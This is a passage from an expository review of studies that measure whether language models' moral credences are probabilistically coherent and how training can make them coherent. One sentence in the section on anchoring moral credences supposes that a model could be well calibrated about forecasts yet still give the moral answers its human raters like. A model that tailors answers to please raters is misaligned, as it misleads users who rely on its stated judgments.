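The small models rejected most proposals whether or not they contained "not". The US models look nearly coherent on average because large errors in opposite directions mostly cancel out. On the robbery, they agreed with "should" in 40% of answers and with "should not" in 2%, a total of 42%. On the medical dilemmas, the US and Chinese models together agreed with "should" in 41% of answers and with "should not" in 93%, a total of 134%.

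A total below 100% can be coherent, because "he should" and "he should not" are both false if the act is optional. Elkins and Chun acknowledge this but think it makes no practical difference. Human coders read 198 of the responses and found only one that called the act permissible but not required. This is some evidence for their view, although the format may have discouraged such answers, since models had to agree or disagree before explaining themselves. The possibility that the act is optional can't explain the total of 134%, because it can only lower the total.

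Even 134% does not prove that the models' credences are incoherent. Suppose a model has coherent credences of 0.4 that a doctor should override a patient's refusal and 0.6 that she should not. It will agree with both claims if it agrees with anything reasonably plausible, and with neither if it agrees only with claims it is nearly sure of. The experiment does show that users can get conflicting advice by changing the wording, which matters whatever the credences are. A proper negation check would ask for probabilities and replace "he should not rob the store" with "it is not true that he should rob the store".

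The agree-or-disagree answers were also unreliable as a record of the models' views. In 13% of the responses that people coded, the explanation contradicted the decision. Reasoning made at least one model, Grok 4.1, more consistent across wordings. Its largest gap between wordings, including two more complicated ones, averaged 47 percentage points without reasoning and 20 points with it.

In a related paper, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), Elkins and Chun came even closer to testing credences. They asked 23 models to agree or disagree with "should" and "should not" statements and to give a confidence level from 0 to 100, but their main analysis uses only the decisions. If we read "agree, 80" as a probability of 0.8 and "disagree, 80" as 0.2, we could use the answers to test the rule that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims can't sum to more than 1. We couldn't use them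 to test the full negation rule, because the act may be optional, in which case neither claim is true. It is also unclear whether a reported confidence of 50 represents even odds or moderate confidence in the decision.

### Uncertainty about whom to save

Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, aimed to measure moral uncertainty and then change it. They used dilemmas modeled on the Moral Machine, a large online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. In one dilemma, the car will kill either three children and two women or five elderly people. Kwon and colleagues wrote 1,000 dilemmas for each of nine contrasts, such as young versus old, more people versus fewer, and humans versus pets, and tested 32 open models on them.

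The researchers began each answer with the word "Case" and compared the token probabilities of "1" and "2". The two probabilities summed to 0.984 on average, and the researchers divided each by their sum so that they would add up to exactly 1. The results can't be used to test the negation rule, because the rescaled probabilities always satisfy it. The study also has no conjunctions or conditional questions, so its data can't test the other coherence rules.

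The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 for a probability of 0.5 and 0 for certainty. They split it into two parts:

total entropy = conditional entropy + mutual information

Total entropy is the entropy of the model's average probability across all dilemmas. Conditional entropy is the model's average uncertainty on each dilemma. Mutual information is the first minus the second, and measures how much the model's answers depend on which dilemma it is given.

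Confidence differed more between models than between kinds of dilemma. Most Gemma models were confident and Llama models tended not to be, whatever the dilemma was about. In the original experiment, people strongly preferred to save more lives but had much weaker preferences about whether the car should swerve or stay on course, whereas most models were about equally confident on both.

To make the models less certain, Kwon and colleagues used dropout, which randomly switches off some of the connections a model uses to relate words to one another. They switched off 5% or 10% of these connections while the models answered, then compared the models' preferences with those of the people in the original experiment. With 10% dropout, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to human preferences, and seven moved further away. For Llama-3.1-70B, the distance from human preferences fell from 0.70 to 0.55.

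Kwon and colleagues interpret this as evidence that reducing overconfidence brings models closer to people, but their figures make that doubtful. Total entropy rose, but nearly all of the increase was in mutual information. Conditional entropy hardly changed, so the models were, on average, about as confident about each dilemma as before.

Suppose, for example, that a model gives "Case 1" a probability of 0.9 in every dilemma, perhaps because it favors the first option. Its total and conditional entropy are both 0.47, and its mutual information is 0. If dropout weakens this bias, the model might give "Case 1" 0.9 in half of the dilemmas and 0.1 in the other half. Conditional entropy stays at 0.47 because the model is just as confident in each dilemma, but total entropy rises to 1 and mutual information to 0.53 because its answers now depend on who would die.

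Even a real fall in confidence would not have shown that the models' uncertainty was better justified, because the benchmark was people's average choices, and most people may be wrong about whom a car should spare.

### Rewording the same dilemma

If a model's moral answers change when only the wording does, its credences may depend on the wording too. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested for such changes in answers using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B chose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other person is, both are, neither is, or there isn't enough information. The researchers used another model to rewrite the posts and collected 129,156 judgments of the rewritten versions.

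| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (disagreement among three repeats) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A remark that praises or blames someone | 10.8% |
| The narrative point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the dilemma | 55.0% |

The last three figures come from 100 unaltered posts. The 55% figure is the least certain, because another model had to infer a verdict from free-form advice.

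Some changes of verdict are reasonable. If a narrator adds that everyone he talked to says he overreacted, that is some evidence that he did. Other changes are harder to defend. One narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. The researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was wrong with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong. Three of the four models then switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

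We can't infer from a changed verdict how much a credence changed. A model that always gives the most probable verdict could switch after its leading probability fell from 0.51 to 0.49, but keep the same verdict after a fall from 0.95 to 0.55. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sampled 15 answers to each of 200 dilemmas and found that rewriting a dilemma changed the verdict more often when a model's answers already varied. Rewriting changed the verdict an estimated 15% to 25% of the time for dilemmas with nearly unanimous answers, compared with 35% to 55% for dilemmas with widely varying answers.

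These frequencies can show whether answers stay the same when the wording changes. They can't show whether a model's probabilities are additive, because they always sum to 1 across the five verdicts. The verdicts would still suit a coherence test, because "both are at fault" is the conjunction of "the narrator is at fault" and "the other person is at fault". A tester could ask for the three probabilities separately and check whether the probability of the conjunction falls within the limits set by the other two.

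In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum looked for contradictions in what models write about four moral scenarios. In one scenario, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. For each scenario, the researchers wrote three prompts in the style of each of three moral theories: deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express. They gave these 36 prompts to three small or mid-sized open models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and got 108 responses. Gemini and human annotators translated the responses into formal logic, and the researchers compared every pair of responses from the same model to the same scenario and theory.

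The study's headline figure is a contradiction rate of up to 78%. That rate is for the dementia scenario under deontology, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Across all four scenarios, the tables show conflicts in 9 of 36 pairs for deontology, 7 of 36 for utilitarianism and 3 of 36 for virtue ethics. That is 18% overall. (The paper gives averages of 22% and about 14% for the last two theories, but its entries for individual scenarios imply 19% and 8%.)

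Some of these contradictions come from the translation. Llama wrote in one response that whether the lie was right depended on motives and consequences, and in another that it depended on weighing honesty against protecting the mother from harm, and on long-term consequences. Someone could easily believe both, but Nokhiz and colleagues wrote each as an "if and only if" statement, one about what the decision is based on and the other about an obligation to weigh considerations, and counted the mismatch as an inconsistency.

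In another case, one of Llama's responses described sharing library funds with small branches as "morally correct", and the translation turned this into an obligation. Llama's other response was that favoring busy branches could be considered justifiable, which contradicts the obligation but not Llama's original wording. The two prompts also included different facts. In one, rural residents had no other internet access, and in the other, equal funding would reduce total library use. The different answers may have been a sensible response to those facts.

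The model's responses contain no probabilities, so we can't use them to test whether its credences satisfy the probability axioms. Even if two responses really did contradict each other, we still wouldn't know the model's credence in either.

### Incoherent preferences and incoherent credences

A model can have incoherent preferences without having incoherent credences. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested preferences with "value ladders", sets of seven outcomes that differ in how much of some good or bad feature they have. One ladder runs from a person's faint contentment for ten minutes to the most intense happiness of their life. A model compared each outcome with the same 30 alternatives, 20 times each. It should choose a better outcome on the ladder over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse one.

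MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, a web summary of the study, reports that GLM-4.5 Hybrid, an open-weight model, chose ten minutes of ordinary happiness over saving one alligator from death less often than it chose ten minutes of mild happiness. The study used ladders of outcomes, in which each step is better than the last. Models identified the better of two steps with an average accuracy of 97.3%, but they were less consistent when comparing the steps with a fixed alternative, such as saving the alligator. Across 16 versions of models, only 59.5% of these ladder comparisons met the standard that a model never choose a better step less often than a worse one. The rate ranged from 10.1% for a model trained only to predict text to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The standard is strict, since one small drop anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure.

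We could treat these choice frequencies as credences and test whether they follow the rule that a claim is never more probable than anything it entails. For example, if mild happiness is better than saving the alligator, greater happiness must be too. But Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, and the models mostly made the same choice every time, so the frequencies are weak evidence of how confident the models were.

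A model with coherent credences can also have preferences that go in a circle. Suppose a model gives a credence of one third to each of three moral theories, which rank three acts from worst to least bad as follows:

- Theory 1: lying, stealing, breaking a promise
- Theory 2: stealing, breaking a promise, lying
- Theory 3: breaking a promise, lying, stealing

Lying is worse than stealing on the first and third theories, so the model's credence in that claim is 2/3. By the same reasoning, it has credence 2/3 that stealing is worse than breaking a promise, and 2/3 that breaking a promise is worse than lying. These credences are coherent because they come from a single probability distribution over theories. But if the model always picks the more probable answer, it will call lying worse than stealing, stealing worse than breaking a promise, and breaking a promise worse than lying.

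A model can rank acts consistently and still have incoherent credences. Suppose it gives 0.9 to "lying is worse than stealing", 0.9 to "stealing is worse than breaking a promise" and 0.6 to "lying is worse than breaking a promise". Its choices form a consistent ranking. But the probability that the first two claims are both true must be at least 0.8, and together they entail the third, so the third should get at least 0.8 as well.

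Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, ran tests that correspond to both examples. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok, which of two moral violations was worse, and read the answer from the probability of the first token. The violations were of seven kinds, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. Each model judged six sets of violations in two orders of presentation, which gave 60 sets of answers.

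A set passed the first test if the model's more probable answers fit a single ranking, and 36 of the 60 sets did. A set passed the second if its probabilities could come from a mixture of rankings, and only 13 did. Wasson and colleagues present both as tests of whether models rank moral values consistently. But if we read each token probability as a credence that one violation is worse than the other, the second is also a test of coherence, because a set passes only if some probability distribution over rankings fits all its probabilities. On that reading, the 47 sets that failed were incoherent.

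That reading is questionable, for the same reason that choosing beef 70% of the time is not a credence of 0.7. The researchers had also switched off the models' reasoning, and the forced choice did not let them answer that two violations were equally bad. The answers also depended heavily on the order of the options. Reversing it changed the model's ranking, or the inconsistencies that kept it from having one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm worst of the seven in one order and sixth in the other.

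Averaging hid most of these failures. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, four of the five models passed both tests. Gemini passed the second test on its averages despite failing it on each of the 12 sets. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, as they can with people's slider ratings, so a tester should check each set of answers before averaging.

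## Training and correcting models for coherence

The simplest way to remove incoherence is to replace a model's answers with the nearest coherent ones. As in the earlier example, replacing 0.7 and 0.4 with 0.65 and 0.35 reduces the total squared error by 0.005 whether or not eating factory-farmed meat is wrong.

A graph shows why the reduction is the same in both cases. With the credence in "wrong" on one axis and the credence in "not wrong" on the other, the coherent pairs lie on a straight line from (1, 0), the perfect answers if the claim is true, to (0, 1), the perfect answers if it is false. The shortest path from (0.7, 0.4) to this line meets it at a right angle at (0.65, 0.35). By Pythagoras's theorem, moving there reduces the squared distance to either end of the line by the squared length of the path, 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

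With more claims, moving a model's credences to the nearest coherent ones reduces the total squared error by at least the squared distance moved. Suppose a model gives 0.5 each to "obligatory", "optional" and "wrong", and exactly one must apply. The nearest coherent credences are one third each, and moving to them reduces the total squared error from 0.75 to 0.67, whichever one applies.

The accuracy argument for coherence relies on a guarantee of such improvements. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves this guarantee for any continuous scoring rule that is "proper". A rule is proper if people expect their best score when they state their real credence. Squared error is proper but absolute error is not, because someone with a credence of 0.6 expects an absolute error of 0.48 if she states 0.6 and only 0.47 if she states 0.65. The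 right correction depends on the rule. Correcting the earlier answers of 0.99 and 0.11 about torturing prisoners for fun gives 0.94 and 0.06 under squared error, and about 0.97 and 0.03 under a logarithmic rule.

### What the correction assumes and promises

All these scores count a claim as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so the guarantee assumes that moral claims have truth values. It still holds if error theorists are right that every claim of the form "this is wrong" is false, because the complement is then true. It can fail if neither a claim nor its complement is true. If we score both as 0, a model that answered 0.3 and 0.4 would have a total squared error of 0.25, and correcting its answers to 0.45 and 0.55 would raise the error to 0.505.

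Even when the guarantee holds, it is weak. If eating factory-farmed meat is not wrong, the total error falls only from 0.850 to 0.845. The guarantee also applies only to the total error. If the practice is wrong, moving one answer from 0.7 to 0.65 makes it less accurate, but the other answer improves by more.

The guarantee also does not ensure that more answers fall on the right side of 0.5. Dragonevskiy corrected a small model's answers to 206 pairs of factual claims. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% when the pair was a claim and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% when the pair was two wordings of the same claim. For example, if a model gives 0.6 and 0.2 to two wordings of a true claim, the correction changes both to 0.4. The squared error falls from 0.80 to 0.72, but both answers are now on the wrong side of 0.5.

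Correction also requires someone to have all the model's answers and to know how the claims are related. A user who asks only whether eating factory-farmed meat is wrong will still get 0.7 unless a developer changes the model.

### A penalty for exploitable answers

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using arbitrage profit as a training penalty. A developer writes claims whose logical relations are known, asks the model for a probability for each, calculates the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting at those probabilities, and adjusts the model to reduce it. The developer doesn't need to know which claims are true, so the method could in principle work with moral claims. The penalty detects every violation of the probability axioms within a set of answers, so if it is zero, those answers are coherent.

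Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions, since a model that plays a utilitarian in one conversation and a Kantian in another should give different probabilities. He also recommends asking the same question in several wordings, so that any differences between the answers add to the penalty. A second model could search for questions on which the first is especially incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar add that the penalty is an exact score for a whole set of answers, which may make training less noisy than it would be with another model as the judge.

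The penalty's weakness is that it treats all coherent answers alike. If a model assigns probability p to a claim and q to its negation, the penalty is |p + q – 1| / 2, which is 0 for 0.65 and 0.35, for 0.5 and 0.5, and for 0 and 1. Andrews therefore intends it to supplement other kinds of training, not replace them.

### Coherent but uninformative

Dragonevskiy's experiments show what can happen when a developer relies too much on such a penalty. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on factual questions with known answers. In some runs he also penalized the model for giving incoherent answers to a claim and its negation, and for answering the same question differently in two formats. He then tested the model on new claims and on questions that required combining several comparisons.

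| Training | Runs | Negation incoherence | Accuracy on facts | Accuracy on chains of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.237 | 55% | 72–73% |
| First experiment: facts only | 4 | 0.331 | 86% | 95% |
| First experiment: facts and penalty | 4 | 0.003 | 79% | 70% |
| Second experiment: facts only | 10 | 0.282 | 83% | 94% |
| Second experiment: facts, penalty and calibration term | 10 | 0.0015 | 85% | 91% |

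Incoherence here means the median arbitrage profit; the pair 0.7 and 0.4, for example, gives a profit of 0.05. In the first experiment, the penalty reduced incoherence more than a hundredfold compared with training on facts alone. But half of the runs with the penalty collapsed, and the model did no better than chance on chains of comparisons. Dragonevskiy found that the model collapsed either by giving 0.5 to everything or by giving extreme probabilities that were coherent but no longer had much to do with the truth.

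In the second experiment, he added a calibration term, which penalizes the squared error of the model's probabilities for claims whose truth is known. He excluded claims about invented people and objects from this term, since 0.5 is an honest answer for them. Eight of the ten runs met his standard for stability, one narrowly missed it, and one deteriorated badly, so the calibration term prevented most collapses but not all.

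The calibration term alone reduced negation incoherence from 0.282 to 0.118, since it trains the model to give opposite answers to a claim and its negation. It did not reduce the differences between formats, the kind of incoherence that the example of Anna and Ben predicts. The average profit from those differences was 0.116 with factual training alone, 0.137 with the calibration term, and 0.041 when Dragonevskiy also used the penalty.

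Some of the coherence carried over to patterns the model had not been trained on. One was transitivity. For example, if one mountain is higher than a second, and the second is higher than a third, the first is higher than the third. Incoherence on this pattern fell from 0.0036 before training to 0.0015, while training on facts alone raised it to 0.020. In the first experiment, incoherence on conjunctions barely changed, from 0.070 before training to 0.069 after. A model trained to pass negation checks on moral claims might therefore still misjudge the probability that two practices are both wrong.

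The penalty also worked on Phi-3.5, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. Its average negation incoherence was 0.076 with the penalty and calibration term and 0.221 without them. On a negation phrase that had not appeared in training, the median was 0.005 instead of 0.126. Results were less stable for a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Its negation incoherence fell to zero, but in one of four runs its performance on facts fell to near chance. This did not happen in four more runs with either a weaker penalty or a stronger calibration term.

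Even before the training, that larger Qwen model gave nearly coherent answers within a single format, but almost all of them were close to 0 or 1. Some of its apparent coherence was therefore due to overconfidence, which a penalty for incoherence cannot correct.

### Training on regrouped options

In *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, Noh, Hong and Kang (2026) trained models on the rule that if A and B exclude each other, the probability of "A or B" must equal the sum of their probabilities. Testing this rule takes more than a pair of claims. They used the d3 family of decision models, which, like Jev, give a probability for each option instead of writing text. In one question about an image, the smallest model gave a probability of 0.98 to the answer that a guitar was to the upper left of a dog. When the researchers merged "upper left" and "bottom right" into one option, the model gave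 it only 0.31.

The CORE method presents each training question several times, with the options merged, split into groups, reordered, removed or added to. The targets for all versions come from the same set of probabilities. Suppose a model initially gives 0.5 to "left", 0.3 to "center" and 0.2 to "right", and the correct answer is "left". CORE gives the model's initial answer a weight of 0.7 and the correct answer a weight of 0.3, so the targets are about 0.65, 0.21 and 0.14. When a version offers "left or center" as a single option, the target for that option is 0.65 + 0.21 = 0.86.

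The table shows results for the smallest model, with 0.85 billion parameters. The violation is how many percentage points of probability would have to move between options to make the model's answer to a regrouped question match its original answer.

| Training | Violation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 60.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers | 19.3 | 66.6% |
| Most coherent alternative on the same regrouped questions | 9.4 | 69.0% |
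| CORE | 5.8 | 67.1% |
| CORE without correct answers | 5.5 | 64.3% |
| CORE with only correct answers | 11.8 | 68.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more accurate but less coherent, as training on facts alone did in Dragonevskiy's experiments. It raised the model's confidence on each question separately, without requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. CORE reduced the violation to between 4.1 and 5.8 points in all five models, the largest of which had 26 billion parameters. In the smallest model, the average probability of the top option hardly changed, so lower confidence doesn't explain the reduction.

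The most interesting result for ethics is that CORE worked without any correct answers. The model's original answers were enough to stop it from becoming coherent in an uninformative way, and adding correct answers mainly made it more accurate.

### What could anchor moral credences

Dragonevskiy's calibration term needs claims whose truth is known, and contested moral claims have no agreed answers. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, notes that calibration, unlike its other examples of consistency, needs an external source of truth. Without one, a developer could leave contested moral claims out of the calibration term, as Dragonevskiy does with invented objects. But 0.5 is an honest answer about an invented object because there is no evidence about it, whereas there are arguments about whether eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, and they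 may support a credence well above or below 0.5.

CORE suggests using the model's own answers as the reference point. If a model gives 0.2 to "obligatory", 0.3 to "optional" and 0.5 to "wrong", a developer could train it to give 0.5 to "not wrong" as well. This would preserve the model's uncertainty but also its mistakes. A model that initially gave 0.02 to "slavery is wrong" would learn to give 0.98 to "slavery is not wrong". The result would also depend on which of the model's conflicting answers the developer used as the reference point.

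Another possible anchor is a set of moral judgments that almost nobody disputes, such as that torturing prisoners for fun is wrong. These would at least rule out the slavery example. But the correct credences are all close to 0 or 1, so a model that is certain about every moral question could get a perfect score. A model also can't learn from them whether its credence about factory farming should be 0.3 or 0.7. Agreement can also be mistaken, as it was in societies where few people objected to slavery.

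Factual questions and forecasts avoid both problems, since their answers don't depend on moral agreement and they can reward every level of confidence. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues found that training a model on the outcomes of forecasts made its forecasts more coherent on Paleka and colleagues' tests, although the training did not target coherence. But good habits about facts may not carry over to ethics. A model could learn to be well calibrated about elections and still give the moral answers its human raters like.

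Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, give some reason to doubt that confidence carries over correctly. They mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with liberal and conservative claims about values. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and the political claims scores in between. They used Llama 3.1 70B to test methods that use no correct answers and methods that learn from easy factual comparisons, and none was reliable. The scores were read from the model without step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that training a recent reasoning model on forecasts would fail.

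Using no anchor carries a further risk, because a model can be consistent about the wrong thing. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) warns that irrelevant features can satisfy consistency requirements. Canavan and colleagues found that, on statements with both a factual rating and a political leaning, most methods picked up the political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. On moral questions, a model could give a high probability to every claim that liberals favor and a low one to its negation. It would pass every negation check even though its probabilities tracked only political leaning. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* favors a method that also looks for answers that help predict one another. This may not solve the problem, since a political ideology also makes a person's answers predictable.

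A developer might instead reward good moral arguments, hoping that good judgments will follow. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) describes a test of this approach at Google DeepMind on a small Gemma model. The model wrote arguments about 156 dilemmas from classic novels, compared them in pairs, and learned from the winners. Before training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous moral scenarios, and afterwards in 6.6%. But when the model was given the two sides of a personal conflict in separate requests, it still sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3%). Its accuracy in identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The researchers measured verdicts, not probabilities, but training can probably make either more consistent without making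 them better.

### Coherence by design

A designer could avoid such training by giving an agent a credence in each moral theory and calculating its other moral credences from those, as Vallinder does. The resulting credences would automatically be coherent, but the designer would still have to choose the initial ones, and any later adjustment could introduce incoherence.

*Accounting for Context* describes a hospital firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two burning rooms. The left room contains insulin, which could save many people if a military blockade continues. The right room contains an unconscious patient who will die without help. The robot has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a deontological theory that includes a rule to save people in immediate danger.

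The robot can't reliably predict how long the blockade will last, so it trusts utilitarianism less about the left room. It multiplies its 0.6 credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 to get 0.06, then rescales this and its 0.4 credence in deontology so that they sum to 1. Its credences for the left room become about 0.13 in utilitarianism and 0.87 in deontology. For the right room they remain 0.6 and 0.4.

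The credences for each room sum to 1, so checking one room alone reveals no incoherence. The credences are incoherent across rooms because the robot gives utilitarianism probabilities of 0.13 and 0.6 at the same time. If the robot traded at those prices, a bettor could buy a ticket that pays £1 if utilitarianism is true for 13p while the robot was considering the left room, and sell it an identical ticket for 60p while it was considering the right. The bettor would keep 47p whether or not utilitarianism is true.

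This can lead the robot to choose an option that every theory it considers ranks lower. In a second version of the example, the robot divides its credence between act utilitarianism, which requires calculating the consequences of each act, and two-level utilitarianism, which requires following rules where they exist and calculating where they don't. Both theories rank the left room higher. The robot doubts all its calculations equally but does not doubt the rule in favor of saving the patient, so only its credences for the right room change.

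| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 |
| Rating by two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 3 |
| Credence in act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Credence in two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| Average rating, weighted by credence | 2.2 | 2.61 |

The robot goes to the right room. If it had used any one set of credences for both rooms, the left room would have scored exactly 1 point more. *Accounting for Context* defends the robot's choice as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. For example, women could have a higher admission rate than men in every department of a university but a lower rate overall, if they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

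This explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the choice. The robot is unsure how long the blockade will last, and that factual question has no bearing on whether utilitarianism is true. The robot could keep its credence in each theory fixed and reduce the number of lives it expects the insulin to save. The right room might then be the better choice under both theories, and the robot could save the patient without being incoherent.

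The numbers might instead represent how far the robot should rely on each theory's verdict about each room. *Accounting for Context* partly treats them this way, since it starts with the share of people who favor each theory and adjusts that number for how well the theory suits the situation. Numbers of this kind are not credences that a theory is true, so they can differ between rooms without violating the probability axioms.
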